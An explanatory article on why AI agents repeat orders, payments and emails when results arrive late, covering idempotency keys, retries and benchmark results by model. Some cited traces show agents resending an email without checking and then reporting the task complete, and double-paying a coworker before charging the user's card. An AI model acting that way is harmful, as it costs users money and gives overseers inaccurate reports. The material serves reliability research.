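# Duplicate actions by AI agents when results appear late

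## What is a duplicate action, and why do late results invite one?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it do things such as click through a web shop, send an email or call a payment service. A duplicate action occurs when the agent does one of these things more times than anyone intended. Late results are a common cause, because an agent that sees no result in the time it allows may act again even though the first attempt has worked or is about to. Web engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades, and agent developers are now trying out their remedies: identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request, checks before repeating an action, and ways to undo the damage.

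Suppose an agent has to buy one desk lamp. It fills in the address, clicks "Place order", waits two seconds and captures the screen. The page hasn't changed and shows no confirmation, so the agent concludes that the click missed and clicks again. But the shop takes four seconds to record an order. It records one for each click, and two lamps arrive.

Agents of this kind work in a loop. The model looks at a screenshot and chooses an action. The harness, which is the software around the model, moves the mouse or presses the keys and returns a result, and the model looks again. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude models operate a desktop, a click only has to return a short text such as "OK". That text confirms that the harness pressed the mouse button, but doesn't show how the shop responded. OpenAI's computer-use guide similarly warns developers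 that the status "completed" on a requested click means only that the model has finished writing the request. The developer's program still has to perform the click.

At least four events lead from the decision to a visible success: the model writes the click, the harness performs it, the shop records the order, and the browser draws the confirmation page. That page is the acknowledgement, the response from which a sender learns that the service has carried out the request. An agent that relies on screenshots finds out that the shop has recorded the order only when the page appears.

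Developers know that screens lag. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click, and the model can ask for a pause of up to 300 seconds. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how computer-use agents recover from errors, reprints the instructions for the agent Evocua-32B, which say that applications may take time to process an action, so the agent may need to wait and take several screenshots. If a program or link still hasn't loaded after the wait, the instructions recommend clicking again with better aim, but they don't specify how long to wait. Anthropic also suggests a prompt that has the model examine a screenshot after every step and try again if the outcome is not correct. This advice makes sense because Claude sometimes assumes that an action worked without checking. But when a "Place order" button is slow to respond, it leads the agent to click again and order the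 second lamp.

Sometimes trying again is right. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, includes a hotel site with a moving promotional pop-up. By the time the agent has studied a screenshot and clicked, the "Close" button has moved, so the click misses and the pop-up stays open. *WebFovea* (2026), a system for agents that browse live websites, compared the page before and after each action, but at first it checked only the main page. It therefore reported "no detectable change" after a successful click inside an embedded frame, and the model abandoned an action that had worked. A timeout, an error or an unchanged screen is called an ambiguous outcome when it could mean either that the action happened or that it did not.

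### Actions that bear repeating and actions that do not

Whether a second attempt does harm depends first on the action. An idempotent action leaves the same result whether the agent does it once or several times. If an agent sets a delivery address to 12 Mill Lane five times, the address is still 12 Mill Lane. Sending a parcel is non-idempotent because each repetition has a new effect, so an agent that does it five times sends five parcels. Jena sorts the methods of the web protocol HTTP this way in a draft on retry-safe requests. GET, PUT and DELETE, which read, replace and remove things, are idempotent, but POST, which web pages generally use to submit an order, is not.

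Two similar actions can differ in whether repeating them has a further effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses a sandbox of six simulated services to study what agents do when a request times out. Its database offers "insert", which adds a row on every call, and "upsert", which creates a row if it is missing and otherwise updates it, so upserting the same row twice leaves one row. Clicks on a screen can differ in the same way. Clicking the option "standard delivery" again leaves it selected, while clicking "Place order" again may create another order.

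An idempotent action can still do harm if it is repeated after something else has changed. Suppose the agent sets the address to Mill Lane, the customer changes it to Station Road, and a late repeat of the agent's request then arrives. The repeat changes the address back, and the parcel goes to Mill Lane. A guarded action avoids this by taking effect only if the record is in a specified state. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's actions at chosen moments and tested a guarded action that moves a case to a new state only if the case is still in a given earlier state.

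### Exactly-once, and why a refund does not erase a duplicate

A customer who requests a non-idempotent action wants exactly-once execution, meaning that every intended effect happens and none happens more often than intended. A duplicate is any execution beyond the number the customer intended, so if they ask for two separate orders, the third order would be the first duplicate.

Li makes this precise with two counts for each effect that a task requires. Let *x* be the number of times the effect took place during the episode, including any that the agent later undid, and *ℓ* the number still standing at the end. The task succeeds if every *ℓ* reaches its required value and the agent has damaged no unrelated record. It counts as exactly-once only if no *x* exceeds the required value either. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice for one invoice, notices, and refunds one charge. Then *ℓ*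 = 1, as required, but *x* = 2, so the task has succeeded even though a duplicate occurred.

A refund doesn't erase a duplicate charge, even though the customer ends up with the right balance. It is a compensating action, a later action that offsets an earlier one. The customer was still without the money for a while, perhaps long enough for another payment to bounce, and the refund is itself a request that can time out. A score based on the final balance would also rate an agent that double-charges and then refunds the same as one that charges once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes a related argument, that a test of tool use should measure both whether the agent reached the correct final state and whether it did so safely. Li's grader can measure both because it reads an effect ledger, a record of every effect that occurred, kept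 separate from what the agent believes.

### One silence, four explanations

Now suppose the agent orders the lamp through a programming interface instead of a web page, and its request times out. At least four things may have happened at the other end.

| What happened at the service | What the agent sees | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| It never executed the request | A timeout | Send the request again |
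| It executed the request, but the acknowledgement got lost | A timeout | Do not send it again; carry on with the task |
| The request is still in progress and will take effect later (a late commit) | A timeout | Start no new order; wait for the first, or ask someone who can see it |
| It executed part of the request | A timeout | Find out what is missing and send only that |

The second column is the same in every row, while the third always differs. The first two rows show the classic form of the problem, in which a sender cannot tell a lost request from a lost acknowledgement. In the late commit, the request is still pending. In Li's standard version of this fault, it takes effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it, whatever the agent does in the meantime. The last row concerns requests with several parts. For example, a service might write the first half of a batch of database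 rows before the connection breaks. Sending the whole batch again duplicates that half, and giving up leaves the second half unwritten.

An agent also can't always tell from an error message whether its action took effect. Li's sandbox returns the same server error, an HTTP 500, whether the service did nothing or did everything the agent asked.

Li made these responses identical byte for byte and found that the agents could not tell the hidden states apart. In 136 pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the timed-out request had taken effect, the agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs. Independent runs of the same situation agreed in 82%, so the hidden difference added nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. These agents called tools through programming interfaces, so applying the result to an agent looking at an unchanged web page is an inference.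 It is a small one, because a screenshot taken before the page updates holds no trace of what the shop has recorded.

Redelivery does not fit the table because the agent sees an ordinary success. The network or a queue delivers one request twice, the service executes both copies, and the agent moves on to its next step, unaware that it has placed two orders. Being careful afterwards is unlikely to help, since nothing prompts the agent to check. To prevent the duplicate, the request has to carry an idempotency key from the start, which is an identifier that lets the service recognise the copy.

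*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a real case from 1 May 2026 in which an agent service received the same request twice. An outside trigger sent the request, and the service began a "rebalance" run. The acknowledgement was lost because a proxy between the two returned an error to the trigger, which sent a byte-identical request eight seconds later. Without a safeguard, the second request would have either started another run or met a conflict error that left the trigger with no record of the first run. The operators added a cache the same day that recognises an identical request from the same sender within 30 seconds and returns the original response.

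### Why neither simple rule works

An agent could follow a fixed rule when a request gets no response, either always retrying or never retrying. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) works out the consequences of such choices. In its test, the agent sees a timeout, and a read-back (a lookup of the current state) returns "not found". The agent still can't tell whether the request failed for good, is still running, or took effect but doesn't show up in the lookup yet.

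If the agent sends a new request without protection against duplicates, the action takes effect once in the first case and twice in the other two. If the agent stops instead, the action is left undone in the first case and takes effect once in the other two.

Liu and colleagues gave the three possibilities equal weight by design, so those fractions don't measure real-world frequencies. Always retrying would do little damage on a service where nearly every timeout means the request never arrived, but it would produce a duplicate nearly every time on a slow service that nearly always finishes the job. The agent can't tell from a timeout alone which kind of service it is using. The harm also depends on the task. Two bank transfers are worse than one late transfer, but never retrying is not always the cautious choice, since alerting the on-call engineer twice is much better than not alerting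 them at all.

A skipped action can also cause errors in later steps. In one of Li's tasks, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket with links to both posts, and emails a summary. If the first post times out and really has failed, but the agent doesn't retry it, the ticket will be missing a link and the email will describe an announcement that never appeared on one of the platforms.

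For a support ticket whose update gets no response, Xu adds a tempting third rule, which is to assume success. Doing so may hide the fact that the update never happened. Stopping is more honest, but it leaves nobody knowing whether the ticket has changed. How the agent stops also matters. In RetryBench, an agent can end by marking the recovery complete or unresolved. The number of effects is the same either way, but a person will know there is still something to find out only if the agent marks the recovery unresolved.

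### How paper offices handled it

Offices had a workable procedure for late replies before they had computers. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009), an essay on making reliable systems from unreliable parts, describes a purchase-order form with several carbon copies and a serial number printed at the top. The buyer submitted the form and filed a copy under the date an answer was due. If none came by then, the buyer asked the other side to locate the form. If the form was lost, the buyer resubmitted the order without changing anything, not even the number of items, and the serial number kept the other side from doing the work twice.

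This procedure works well because the buyer never has to find out which row of the table applies. Whether the first form is lost, lying in a tray or already dealt with, the buyer can safely send an identical form with the same number, provided that the receiving office checks the numbers to avoid processing the same request twice. Inquiring first saves effort, but the protection comes from the number.

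Helland and Campbell find the same pattern in bank cheques and computer systems. The cheque number, bank and account together identify each payment. In computer systems, a program starts a timer when it sends a request and sends the request again if the timer runs out. The receiving system must then recognise the repeat, or a customer who ordered one book online will be sent two. The agent ordering the desk lamp did not make its second order recognisable as a repeat. Unless the shop's page prevents it, a second click on "Place order" is like a new form with a new serial number, and the shop can't tell it from the order of a customer who wants two lamps.

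## By what routes does an agent come to repeat an action?

The second desk lamp arrived because the model clicked twice, but a duplicate order can also start outside the model. A library that sends requests over the network may retry without informing the model, a restarted program may redo its last step, and a queue may hand the agent the same job twice. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, which describes an agent that moves cryptocurrency for its users, treats such causes as independent, so fixing one leaves the others in place. In one incident it describes, the software reported that a swap of 200 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, had failed when it had gone through. A retry repeated the swap, which cost real money.

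### The model takes an unchanged screen for a failed click

When a model wrongly treats an unchanged screen as a sign of a missed click, as with the desk lamp, it clicks again. The next screenshot probably looks the same, so it doesn't reveal the mistake, and the model may keep clicking.

At least one small model often falls into this loop. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to work from screenshots alone, using examples from about 200,000 websites. They then sorted 100 of its runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, by outcome. In the most common outcome, which occurred in 29 runs, the model clicked the same point at least four times while the page stayed the same. It could have waited instead, since "wait" is one of its nine possible actions. Only 11 runs finished properly. The 29% rate can't be generalized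 to other agents, since this model completes 33.3% of the benchmark's tasks and the best agent in the same comparison completes 78.7%.

The figure doesn't count duplicates either. Tang and colleagues attribute the loops to clicks that hit the wrong element and to the model's failure to notice that nothing had happened. If they are right, the extra clicks only wasted time. If a button doesn't work, perhaps because its script never loaded, clicking it four times sends nothing to the shop. But if the button is "Pay" and the shop takes ten seconds to respond, each click may send another payment request, and the customer pays four times unless the page or the shop blocks the extra requests. Both cases would count as click loops, because the definition depends only on whether the page changed. The model was unlikely to learn the difference in training, since Tang and colleagues left out tasks that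 need registration, login or payment.

An agent makes more extra clicks when the page is slower or the agent is faster. If the page changes *L* seconds after the first click, and the agent clicks every *c* seconds until then, it clicks *L*/*c* times in total, rounded up. An agent that clicks every two seconds clicks twice during a four-second delay and five times during a ten-second delay. An agent twice as fast would click ten times in those ten seconds, so speeding up an agent without changing how it decides to retry produces more duplicate clicks.

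An agent can't tell whether its action took effect by looking harder at the screenshot. *Lost in Recovery* points out that a hidden configuration file can change while the screen stays the same. The study therefore counts two states of a computer as equal only if they look the same and the same next actions lead to the same result from both. An agent on a payment page can't use that test to check whether its payment went through, because it would have to submit the payment again.

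### Agents that meet delays and error pages

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested what web agents do when pages arrive late or broken. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the website, altered some of the responses. It imitated network errors by adding a ten-second delay and showing an error page, and server errors by returning an HTTP 500. It could also delay a page's scripts for ten seconds, which left some buttons missing or not working.

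The main runs used GPT-4o on three existing benchmarks. Kara and colleagues also tried adding a prompt that advised the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, refresh prompt | Server error | Server error, refresh prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
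| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agents mostly failed by giving up. Their average run shrank from 12.6 steps to about three under either error. Kara and colleagues expected an agent to refresh the page and try again, as a person would. Their prompt at least doubled the number of steps and recovered part of the loss. It helped less on REAL, where success after network errors fell slightly. The WebVoyager gains are less certain, because the paper's text reports an improvement of only 0.25% after server errors, while its table shows a rise from 30% to 41%.

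Refreshing makes sense for a page that only displays something. It is riskier just after the agent has submitted a form, because reloading the resulting page can submit the form again, though browsers usually ask first. In WAREX, the website may have processed a request even when the agent sees an error page, because the proxy can replace a response that the site has already produced. An agent that submits an order and sees a 500 error may therefore have placed the order. If so, reloading the shop and submitting the form again places a second order.

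Timing problems also cause failures in agents built on models newer than GPT-4o. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed web and mobile tasks in 42 ways and tested seven agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others set up to use GPT-5.5 where compatible. Timing disturbances, which included incoming phone calls and notifications as well as slow pages, cut the success rate by 35.3% relative to undisturbed runs, compared with 16.0% for changes in how the screen looked. Persistence seems to help on these tasks. The agent that completed the most tasks under disturbance also departed furthest from its usual sequence of actions, which Wu and colleagues think is consistent with repeated attempts to find the right target and recover.

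None of these three studies shows how often a clicking agent orders or sends something twice. Tang and colleagues looked for repeated clicks, Kara and colleagues measured completed tasks, steps and page reloads, and Wu and colleagues scored success, safety and changes in the sequence of actions. To count duplicates, they would have needed a record of what each website carried out. Without that record, duplicate orders can only be inferred from repeated clicks.

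### What prompts tell agents to do about it

Some developers try to prevent these mistakes with instructions. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the instructions by analyzing an agent's runs on test websites, including the failures, and revising the agent's prompt step by step. The finished prompts contain a good deal of advice about late results.

Content on the test shop loads late, so the agent must not assume that a page is really empty just after a checkout step. Its prompt gives it no "wait" action, so it has to scroll or do something else harmless while it waits. On the shop's administration pages, a table that shows "0 records found" is probably still loading. The agent has to scroll and then clear any hidden filters before it concludes that an item is missing or creates a new one. Otherwise, it could create a product that was already in the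 shop.

The same prompts deal with errors from the harness, which returns an internal error about an attribute called "cleaned_html" after some successful clicks. The agent has to ignore the error and continue with the menu or page that its click opened. An agent that believed the error would click again, even though the website had responded correctly and on time.

Another rule, for a test copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, bans repeating any action that left the page unchanged. The agent must choose a different element or tool instead. The rule would stop the click loops in BrowserForge, but it wouldn't always stop a second submission. The same prompt also includes a tip to press Enter in a text field when a form has no visible submit button. If a click on "Create" seems to have failed, the agent could press Enter instead and submit the form twice without breaking the rule.

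The most drastic rule applies when the agent submits a form to create a group or project on the same GitLab site and gets a 404 "Not Found" page. The agent must assume that the site has created the item and declare the task complete, without resubmitting the form, going back or checking elsewhere. A second part of the agent's prompt extends the assumption of success to 500 errors, but there the agent must leave the error page and verify the result before it finishes. Neither part lets the agent resubmit the form, but their instructions about checking contradict each other.

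The rule may well be right for this site, since the prompt attributes the 404 to a known bug in how the site redirects the browser. On another site, the same rule could prevent duplicates but leave required work undone. Suppose that site returns a 500 because its database is down and it has saved nothing. Under the version that forbids checking, the agent announces a new group that doesn't exist. If the rule requires checking, the agent discovers that the group is missing, but it still can't create the group if it takes the ban on resubmitting literally.

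The prompt's good results don't show that the rule is safe elsewhere. Success on GitLab tasks rose from 78.2% to 84.6%, but that gain came from the whole prompt, and the test tasks came from the same GitLab site as the training tasks. Yu and colleagues warn that a temporary fault can lead automatic revision to add a wrong instruction. If a shop's purchase button is broken for a while, the revised prompt may send the agent looking for other ways to buy, even though the button will work again.

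### The model loses its record of the action

A model's only record of earlier steps is the text and images that the harness includes with each new request. On a long task, this material outgrows the available space, so a harness may drop old screenshots or replace early steps with a summary.

An agent can repeat an action when a summary of its earlier steps omits that action. Suppose an agent has twenty errands and orders a lamp at step 12. At step 90, the harness summarizes the early steps in a few lines that mention comparing lamps and filling in an address but omit the order. The agent goes through its list, finds no sign that it has bought a lamp, and buys another. This can happen even if the shop responded promptly, but a late response makes it more likely because a summary written before the confirmation arrives cannot include it.

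That account is inferred from how harnesses work, and Li's experiments don't measure how often this happens. The experiments use short to medium-length tasks, and Li notes that harnesses that summarise in other ways may behave differently.

An outdated entry left in the history can also mislead an agent. In the cryptocurrency system, an agent wrongly concluded that a user had no account at an exchange and kept repeating this after the cause of the error was gone. An outdated note that a payment failed could similarly lead an agent to pay a second time.

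*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a way to keep such details recoverable. One program appends every event to a record that nothing may alter, and another derives summaries from that record. If a summary omits the lamp order, the harness can produce a better one from the record, which would be impossible if the summary had overwritten the original history. The better summary can prevent a duplicate order only if the harness produces it before the agent orders again.

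### The client library retries below the model

Agents usually reach online services through a client library, which is software that sends requests and handles errors. Many libraries automatically retry a request that times out. Suppose the model makes one request to charge a customer. The service makes the charge, but its response gets lost. The library times out and resends the request, and the service charges the customer again. This time the response arrives, and the model receives one success for the one request it made.

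Li measured the effect of automatic retries with a wrapper that imitates common library settings. It retried timeouts, server errors and "too many requests" errors up to three times, with growing pauses. With the wrapper, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% across four models working under injected faults.

The wrapper also removed most of the difference between careful and careless models. The four models scored between 59% and 79% without it, but between 48% and 51% with it. A careful model does well by checking whether an action took effect before repeating it, but the wrapper had repeated the action before the model could check.

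With the wrapper, agents were charging customers twice, but only a count of the effects shows this. A developer could easily mistake the wrapper for an improvement, because the agents still completed nearly every task, the average number of tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6, and the simulated time per task fell from 1.7 minutes to 0.7.

Automatic retries are not always harmful. Li tried a second wrapper that retried only "too many requests" and "service unavailable" errors, which in this sandbox mean that the service has not executed the request. Exactly-once success stayed within about a point of the result without a wrapper. The harm came from also retrying after timeouts and general server errors, which are less clear evidence that the request failed.

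Retries at different levels also multiply. A library that allows three retries can send a request four times. If all four attempts time out and the model then calls the tool again, the service may receive eight requests for one intended charge. Jarmak adds that unrestricted retries put the most extra load on a service when its capacity has fallen. That can slow the service further and produce more late results, which trigger more retries.

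### A program restarts without knowing what it finished

Long-running agents often depend on a runtime that saves their progress, so that a new process can take over after a crash. This is called durable execution. Suppose the runtime sends a payment request and the payment service charges the card, but the process crashes before recording that the payment is complete. The new process reads the saved progress, finds no record that the payment is complete, and sends the request again.

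Saving the note before sending the request doesn't solve the problem, because if the runtime crashes in between, its replacement sees the payment marked complete and skips it, though it never happened. The charge takes place in the payment service's system and the note goes into the runtime's own storage, so one always comes before the other, and a crash can fall between them. Faster saving shortens this gap, which Jarmak calls "the interval that cannot be closed", but can't remove it.

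Jarmak's approach is to make a repeat harmless. The first process saves what it intends to do, along with an identifier for the operation, before it sends anything. If it dies, the replacement sends the request again under the same identifier. The payment service then has to return the earlier result, end up in the same state as after a single request, or force someone to work out what happened. Careful record-keeping by the runtime is therefore not enough if the service ignores the identifier.

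A runtime can also mistake a slow process for a crashed one. If it starts a replacement when a process falls silent, the original may still be running, and both then work on the same task. In Jarmak's solution, each assignment carries a number that increases whenever the task is reassigned, and the system that receives the action rejects any request with an outdated number. The receiving system has to make this check because the original process cannot detect that it has been replaced.

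### A queue or webhook delivers the request twice

Redelivery can make a service execute one tool call twice. It can also start the whole agent twice, if the message that gives the agent its task is redelivered. A customer might then get two emails, even though each run carefully checked its email and sent it only once.

The incident of 1 May 2026 began on the incoming side, when a sender repeated its request after an acknowledgement was lost. The request was a webhook, a message that one program automatically sends to another when something happens. Neither the model nor its tools had made a mistake. Many delivery systems are designed to guarantee that each message arrives at least once, so they resend it if they receive no acknowledgement.

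The operators' 30-second cache, described in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, detects only exact copies. This works when a sender stores a message and resends the same bytes. The cache misses a repeat that arrives after 30 seconds or lists the same information in a different order. It can also block a legitimate request if a customer wants the same thing twice within 30 seconds.

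If a repeat gets past this check, it may be harder to recognise at later stages. The agent's second run has no failed action in its history, so it has no particular reason to look for an earlier email. The model may also word the second email differently, and a mail service that compares messages byte for byte will then treat the two as unrelated.

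## How often do agents duplicate an action when the outcome is unclear?

The best current models almost never repeat an action that has taken effect when only the acknowledgement is missing, but most of them usually repeat it when the first request is still pending. The main evidence comes from LIMBO, the sandbox of simulated services in which Li tested nine models over 25,930 episodes, each one agent's attempt at one task. LIMBO's effect ledger let Li count duplicates, which wasn't possible in the studies of clicking agents.

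### How LIMBO creates an unclear outcome

The six services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Twelve task templates use them. In one, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance department. In another, it installs a new software version on a test system and then on the live one. The longest template, an urgent software fix, needs about ten actions across five services. An agent can make up to 40 tool calls. Besides using the services, it can wait, ask a simulated human operator for help, or finish with a report that lists any actions it is unsure about.

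The services differ in their tool contracts, meaning what they guarantee about each action. Of the eleven non-idempotent actions, only charging a customer and posting on Mastodon accept an idempotency key. A new charge or database row shows up in a lookup immediately, but a sent email can take two minutes to appear in a search, and a Weibo post can take three. There is no lookup for posts on X.

In a typical episode, everything works until the agent makes one particular request, and then the sandbox injects one of twelve faults:

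- Four are timeouts. The service has done nothing, has done everything, will act 90 seconds after the request, or will act after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
- Two are HTTP 500 server errors, one with an effect behind it and one without.
- One is a timeout halfway through a batch of database rows.
- One is redelivery.
- Four say plainly that the request failed: a service that is briefly unavailable, a rate limit, a lasting outage, and a rejected request whose field name has changed.

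Every model faces the same tasks with the same faults at the same points. Some episodes are the matched pairs described earlier, which differ only in whether the service acted. An agent that always retries or never retries can't do well in both episodes of a pair. When an episode ends, any pending requests complete, and then a program rather than a language model checks the ledger.

### Which faults lead to duplicates

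The main comparison ran each of nine models in a simple loop without a commercial harness. It used eleven of the faults, leaving out the random delay. Li classes six of the models as frontier models and two, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, as weaker. The averages exclude the ninth, GPT-4.1, because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate action.

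| Fault | What the agent sees | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the action took effect | HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models rarely duplicate an action after a lost acknowledgement because they nearly always check the current state before acting again. The low rate isn't explained by refusing to retry, since agents completed 99% of the tasks when the service had done nothing. They produced duplicates in 0.6% of those episodes. The duplicate rate was 0.4% after the plainly worded failures and zero in episodes without a fault.

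A server error misleads models more often than a timeout does, although it is no better evidence that the action failed. In one published trace, GPT-5.4 mini emails a release announcement and gets a 500 error, but the email has gone out. The model sends it again at once, without searching the Sent folder, and reports the task as complete.

Checking before a retry doesn't prevent a duplicate if the original action commits after the check. In another trace, Claude Opus 5.5 posts a product announcement on LinkedIn and the request times out. It lists the latest LinkedIn posts, doesn't find the announcement, and posts it again. Ninety seconds after the first request, the original post appears as well. Claude acted correctly by the standards of the lost-acknowledgement test, and its lookup was accurate because the original post didn't exist yet. Waiting longer before the lookup would help, but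 it's reliable only if the agent knows how long a request can stay pending.

The 74% for redelivery mostly reflects which actions Li chose to test. The service duplicates any non-idempotent action that arrives without a key, whichever model sent it. Going by the task list, roughly three quarters of the requests that could receive a fault were of this kind, which explains why all eight models in the averages scored 74% or 75%. The same models would have scored lower on a benchmark with more billing tasks and fewer emails.

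### How much the models differ

Frontier models differ far more on late commits than on lost acknowledgements. The first results column in the next table combines lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, all of which an agent can resolve with a lookup. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Duplicates, lookup settles it | Duplicates, late commit | Exactly-once success, all faults |
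|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% (13–42) | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% (30–63) | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% (48–79) | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% (51–82) | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% (42–75) | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% (55–85) | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% (52–83) | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% (54–84) | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% (66–93) | 51% |

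The intervals are wide because the episodes come from only twelve templates, and episodes from the same template tend to have similar outcomes. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is large enough to be clear despite this, but the three-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to show a difference between them.

A late-commit rate of 68% is also close to the maximum. About a quarter of the tested actions are idempotent or accept a key, and a model that uses keys whenever it can will rarely duplicate those. Its highest possible rate is therefore around 74%, the same as for redelivery. Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated roughly nine in ten of the remaining actions, and GPT-6 Astra about a third.

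Agents create fewer duplicates when they don't resend a pending request. Across the eight models, duplicates occurred in about 1% of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the request, compared with 69% of the 297 episodes in which it did so within a minute. GPT-6 Astra encountered the same LinkedIn fault as Claude Opus 5.5 and also looked for the missing post, but it then asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once.

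### Does the model or the service matter more?

How often agents duplicate an action depends on whether a lookup can establish what happened. Li fitted a statistical model that predicts duplicates from which language model was acting, what the tool contract offered, and which fault occurred. McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how well such a model fits, is 1 − ln *L* / ln *L*₀, where *L* is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed outcomes and *L*₀ is the probability under a model that predicts the same duplicate rate for every episode. Li divided the pseudo-R² among the factors using Shapley shares, which are calculated by adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one improves the fit.

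When a lookup can establish whether an action took effect, the language model accounts for 53% of the explained variance, the contract for 30% and the type of fault for 18%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounts for 81% and the language model for only 8%. The frontier models' results show why the contract matters so much. Excluding redelivery, when an action had taken effect or was about to, these models duplicated 1.5% of the actions that accept a key, none of the idempotent ones, and about 30% of the non-idempotent ones that have no key but that an agent can look up. Duplicates fell sharply in a further experiment that offered a key on every non-idempotent action.

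These percentages depend on which models Li tested and how Li grouped the faults. The language model's share is as high as 53% partly because Li tested weak models alongside strong ones. In a second set of runs with only frontier models, the language model's share was 39% and the contract's was 42%. Li decided to split the faults into two groups after planning the study. The original analysis pooled them and put the language model's share at just 9%, which would have hidden how much a good model helps after a lost acknowledgement.

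The harness made very little difference. Li ran the same tasks in three commercial or publicly available command-line agents: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Duplicate rates were 27%, 29% and 30%, compared with 26% in the simple loop. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model run in all four harnesses, duplicated 71% of late commits in Copilot and 67% in each of the other three.

The automatic retries described earlier did far more damage, but these three products evidently don't resend timed-out requests automatically, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in at most 2% of their episodes where a lookup could show whether the first request had succeeded. Li also removed some of the differences between harnesses by giving them all the same introductory instructions, limiting them to the sandbox's tools where possible, and clearing their memory before each episode.

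### What the instructions change

Every LIMBO task ends by asking that each action happen exactly once. Few users would think to add this, so Li removed it and reran the same episodes on six models. For faults where the agent can look up whether the action went through, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The late-commit duplicate rate rose from 58% to 71%. The redelivery rate barely changed, as expected, since the agent sees no sign of trouble in those cases. The rates in the tables therefore probably understate how often agents duplicate actions on ordinary requests.

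Tool descriptions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. Removing every statement about lookup delays raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34% in a matched set of episodes. Adding a warning that an action is not idempotent didn't reduce duplicates (24%), and two rewordings of the general instructions didn't change the rate.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice. Liu and colleagues asked models to pick one of four actions after a timeout and an empty lookup, with no key available. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 76%. Both chose it less often when "retry" was listed first, by 17 percentage points for Terra and 22 to 27 for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues don't know why, and most of the effect came from two of their four tasks.

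### Why other tests give different rates

The same model can behave very differently in different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's late-commit episodes. In a single-decision test by Liu and colleagues, it declined to retry all 128 times and left the matter unresolved. Liu and colleagues note that the tasks, contracts and settings differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that the single-decision test ends after one answer, while an agent in LIMBO still has to open a ticket and send an email, and has up to 40 calls in which to change its decision.

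Two other projects are similar to LIMBO. *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) introduced the method of pairing identical timeouts with and without a hidden effect, using 81 templates for software engineering tasks. According to Li, the five models in that study retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the status or had a stable key. The frontier models in LIMBO did much better, but the difference could come from the models or the prompts. *IdempotencyBench* (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) also counts duplicates against a hidden ledger. Its reported results come from scripted agents that follow fixed rules, so they show what a given retry rule does but not how often a language model would follow it.

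*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software retries after a lost acknowledgement. The tests used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the harness repeated a failed call up to three times. Duplicates occurred in 512 of 960 trials, or 53%, but the rate varied sharply across the twelve tasks. Five tasks had no protection, and all 400 of their trials ended in a duplicate. On a database task, the rate was zero because the database refused to apply the same change twice. The 53% therefore reflects the choice of services at least as much as the retry rule. As in LIMBO, the surrounding software made little difference. Agents built on two different frameworks recovered from 47.0% and 46.5% of the faults in tasks they could otherwise complete.

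### One coworker, paid once or twice

A small difference can separate a correct run from a duplicate payment, as a case from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine everyday apps such as Venmo and Gmail, shows. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to send $200 on Venmo to each of eight coworkers and then email them. The first payment, to Alex, went through, but the agent received a 500 error.

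In one run, Claude looked up its payments to Alex, found the $200, and went on to the other seven coworkers. In another run of the same task, it restarted the payments from Alex without checking, so Alex received $400. The extra payment emptied the user's Venmo balance, so Claude charged the last coworker's $200 to the user's card.

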